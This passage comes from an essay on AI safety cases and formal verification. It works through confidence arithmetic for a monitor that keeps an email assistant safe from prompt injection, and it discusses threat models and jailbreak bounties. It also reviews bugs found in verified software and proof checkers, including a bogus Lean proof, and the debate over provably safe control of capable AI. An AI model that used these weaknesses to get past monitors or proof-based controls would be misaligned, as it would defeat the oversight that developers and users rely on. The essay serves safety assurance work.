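If all four premises hold, so does the claim. The claim can therefore be false only if at least one premise fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

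0.10 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.26

The claim holds with probability at least 0.74. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend this cautious rule in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety cases. The rule doesn't require the premises to be independent. If they were, the company could multiply their probabilities and get 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.76. Adding the chances of failure allows for the worst case, in which no two premises ever fail together. If failures tend to coincide, perhaps because the same rushed team wrote the code and the policy, the probability that all four premises hold is higher, but it can't exceed 0.90.

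The calculation shows where more work would help. Removing all doubt about the signatures would raise the guaranteed figure only to 0.75, while halving the doubt about the attack model would raise it to 0.79. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the proof contains an error, as OCB2's proof did. A company with a long proof that no computer has checked should add a fifth term for that chance.

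The 0.74 is the probability that the claim is true, not the share of attacks that the monitor blocks. If the claim is false, an attacker who knows the hole may succeed every time. The 0.26 probability that the claim is false is not the probability of a disaster, because somebody still has to find the hole and use it. But for the worst harms, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable risk over a whole deployment. A developer with that target could not rely on this argument alone.

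The sum quickly becomes uninformative in larger cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies it to a small part of a case about cyberattacks, with seven separate judgements. With the example figures, the guaranteed confidence is zero, while multiplication gives 0.2. To guarantee 95 percent, each judgement would need about 99.3 percent confidence. The paper also cites interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of such calculations and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little meaning to the absolute values and recommend using them to compare arguments. That seems the right use here too, because nobody can justify a figure like 0.74 to two decimal places.

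### Will attackers stay within the model?

The first probability is the hardest to estimate because experts have to judge the chance that somebody will invent an attack they haven't thought of. For the others, they can read the code, compare the policy with known incidents and look up how long a mathematical problem has gone unsolved. Developers can watch for new attacks after release, but it is equally hard to say how well they would recognise one.

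A broad threat model leaves attackers fewer ways around it. The company's theorem holds even if the outsider writes emails of any length and the AI model obeys all of them, so a cleverer prompt injection cannot defeat it. People can list the attacks it doesn't cover, such as a stolen signing key or a break-in at the mail server, and examine them one by one, but they can't infer how likely those events are from the breadth of the threat model.

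A record of failed attacks gives a rough estimate of the chance that a system will be broken. Suppose that chance is unknown but the same each year, and that every value seemed equally plausible at the start. After n years without a break, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which is 25 percent after two years and 4.5 percent after 20. AI makes the assumption of a constant chance doubtful, as the AI-discovered attack on HAWK showed. Years without a break are also weak evidence if nobody has tried to attack the product. The company should therefore record who tried, for how long, with which tools, and whether they had the full design.

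An unclaimed bounty is evidence about the price of an attack. In the example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the developer pays for reported jailbreaks and also buys them on black markets whenever a novice, defined as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, could afford them. If a well-publicised prize of that size goes unclaimed, novices probably can't buy an attack, but a criminal group that expects to earn millions may already have one and choose not to report it. A bounty that pays only for wins in the security game tests the part that the theorem already covers, so the developer should pay for anything that makes the claim false, including a bug in the mail software.

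The premise is also easier to support over a short period. In the 2025 example, the developer forecasts the risk one month ahead and commits to fixing the safeguards, or restricting access, before the risk passes the threshold. The developer then only needs confidence that nobody will step outside the model before it can respond. This works better for harm that builds up slowly than for leaks of private mail, which nobody can undo.

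### Bugs around verified code

There is more evidence about the third premise, because programmers have used formal verification for decades. They write a specification of what a program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found in more than eight months of searching, in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. None of the bugs were in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. One system relied on the operating system to deliver each client's request in one piece, and crashed when a request arrived in parts. Two of the tool bugs could make the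 tools accept incorrect programs.

The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testers knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For the email assistant, the equivalent parts are the code that extracts addresses from a request and the code that passes approved mail to the server.

Recent findings about cryptographic software are less reassuring, because some of the errors were in the verified part. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

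Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, explains three of these. Two were mistakes in the specification of ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard. One formula rounded incorrectly, so at one setting it returned 832 for an input of 0 when it should have returned 0. The code that people ran was correct, so a proof that it matched this specification could not have succeeded, but the software that built the library accepted that step without checking it. The third error was a statement that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. Nobody noticed it because the system skipped slow proofs by default, and the documentation listed the file as fully verified.

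Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells security audits and has released a competitor to hpke-rs, so the company has an interest in the dispute. But anyone can check the errors in the public code. Bhargavan (2026) defends Cryspen's approach in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Verification rules out whole classes of bugs, so reviewers can concentrate on the remaining code. Parts of HACL*, an older verified library, run in Firefox and Linux. In nine years of use, most of its bugs were in small unverified pieces, and its developers twice had to correct a specification.

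These positions are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but thinks Amazon manages them better because it documents what the proofs cover and rechecks the proofs automatically whenever the code changes. A reviewer of the email assistant should ask for the same documentation and automatic checks before accepting a figure as low as 0.05.

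### What a proof checker removes

A machine-checked proof rules out logical errors like the one in OCB2's proof, if the checker works and someone runs it. Until recently, few developers could put in the work such a proof required. The team behind seL4, a verified operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), several language models can now do this kind of work for a small data-decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

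AI-written proofs can be as good as any others, because the proof checker works the same way whoever wrote them. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in the proof checker Lean. Another AI agent ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on, and a way to crash lean-zip's unverified archive reader.

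People who rely on a proof also have to trust the program that checks it. In July 2026, Lean's developers corrected an error in its kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid (Lean, 2026). A malicious program running alongside the kernel could have made it accept any statement, but the error did not affect the separate tool that the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

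Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The kernel was sound this time, but one text-handling function gave a different result when compiled than its logical definition required, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. Lean's list of assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler, so a careful reader could have caught the trick. Anyone who accepts a proof from an AI model should read that list and use a separate checker.

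No checker can establish whether a rule about addresses is the rule that customers need. The assistant may obey the rule and still give its user a false summary. People who understand the possible harms have to compare them with the policy to support the fourth premise. The 2025 safety case includes a similar claim that the assistant cannot cause the harm by any route other than the one the developer studied. AI can suggest routes that the reviewers missed, but the reviewers still have to decide which harms matter.

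### How far can proof go?

Some researchers want to extend proof from individual safeguards to the control of very capable AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their best argument is that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a program of only 300 lines can check it. They propose hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof that it obeys agreed safety rules. They doubt that anyone can verify large neural networks directly, so they expect AI to write ordinary programs, with proofs, for the most dangerous tasks.

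*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, gives these proposals a general form. They combine a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier. The result may be a bound on the probability of breaking the specification rather than a proof that it will never be broken. The guarantee is relative to the world model, which may leave out much of the world but should include every effect relevant to the specification.

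Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This gave them a guarantee about bugs in the code, but it did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect code would leave most of the risk in place. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would be far harder, since a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

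In reply, Omohundro points out that engineers can prove bounds without simulating anything. For example, a weight that swings on a frictionless spring keeps its total energy E, so it never moves further from its resting point than √(2E/k), where k is the stiffness of the spring. Engineers also don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design the ones they need so that such proofs exist. A reader of Dickson's essay adds that the proposals include more modest goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a given list. Proving this would not require simulating a human body, but a new pathogen might not be on the list.

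Omohundro also describes the limits of such models. In the Rowhammer attack, an adversary changes data in a memory chip by exploiting electrical effects that the digital description of the chip leaves out. Omohundro proposes modeling the electronics as well and proving security against adversaries "in a specified class". Cryptographers use the same method, and in both cases the proof does not cover attackers outside the class.

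Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort directly into threat modelling, and doubts that hand-checkable programs can compete with neural networks at what networks do best. Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* offers a small counterexample. An automated method extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add and rewrote it as an ordinary program, and a proof then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly. However, there is no exact definition of a good email summary, as there is of addition.

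Since 2024, AI has made proofs easy to produce, as Omohundro expected. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proving but expected the models and specifications to remain the bottleneck, and several of the errors in libcrux were in those parts. How much a proof can achieve therefore depends on how much of the world the claim involves. The rule about addresses needs a world model with little more than a list of tools and recipients, whereas a rule that an assistant must never help anyone do harm would need a model of what people do with the assistant's answers. Hatfield-Dodds is right that a formal model can't replace threat modelling, but writing one forces people to state what they have left out.

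Dickson also points out that, even with the simple rule, a customer who reaches the email assistant over the internet cannot tell whether the company is running the monitor that the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro would have the hardware check this, but the customer would then have to trust the hardware. Dickson expects such guarantees to require continuous inspections with full access to the code and machines, and doubts that the leading AI companies would agree to them.
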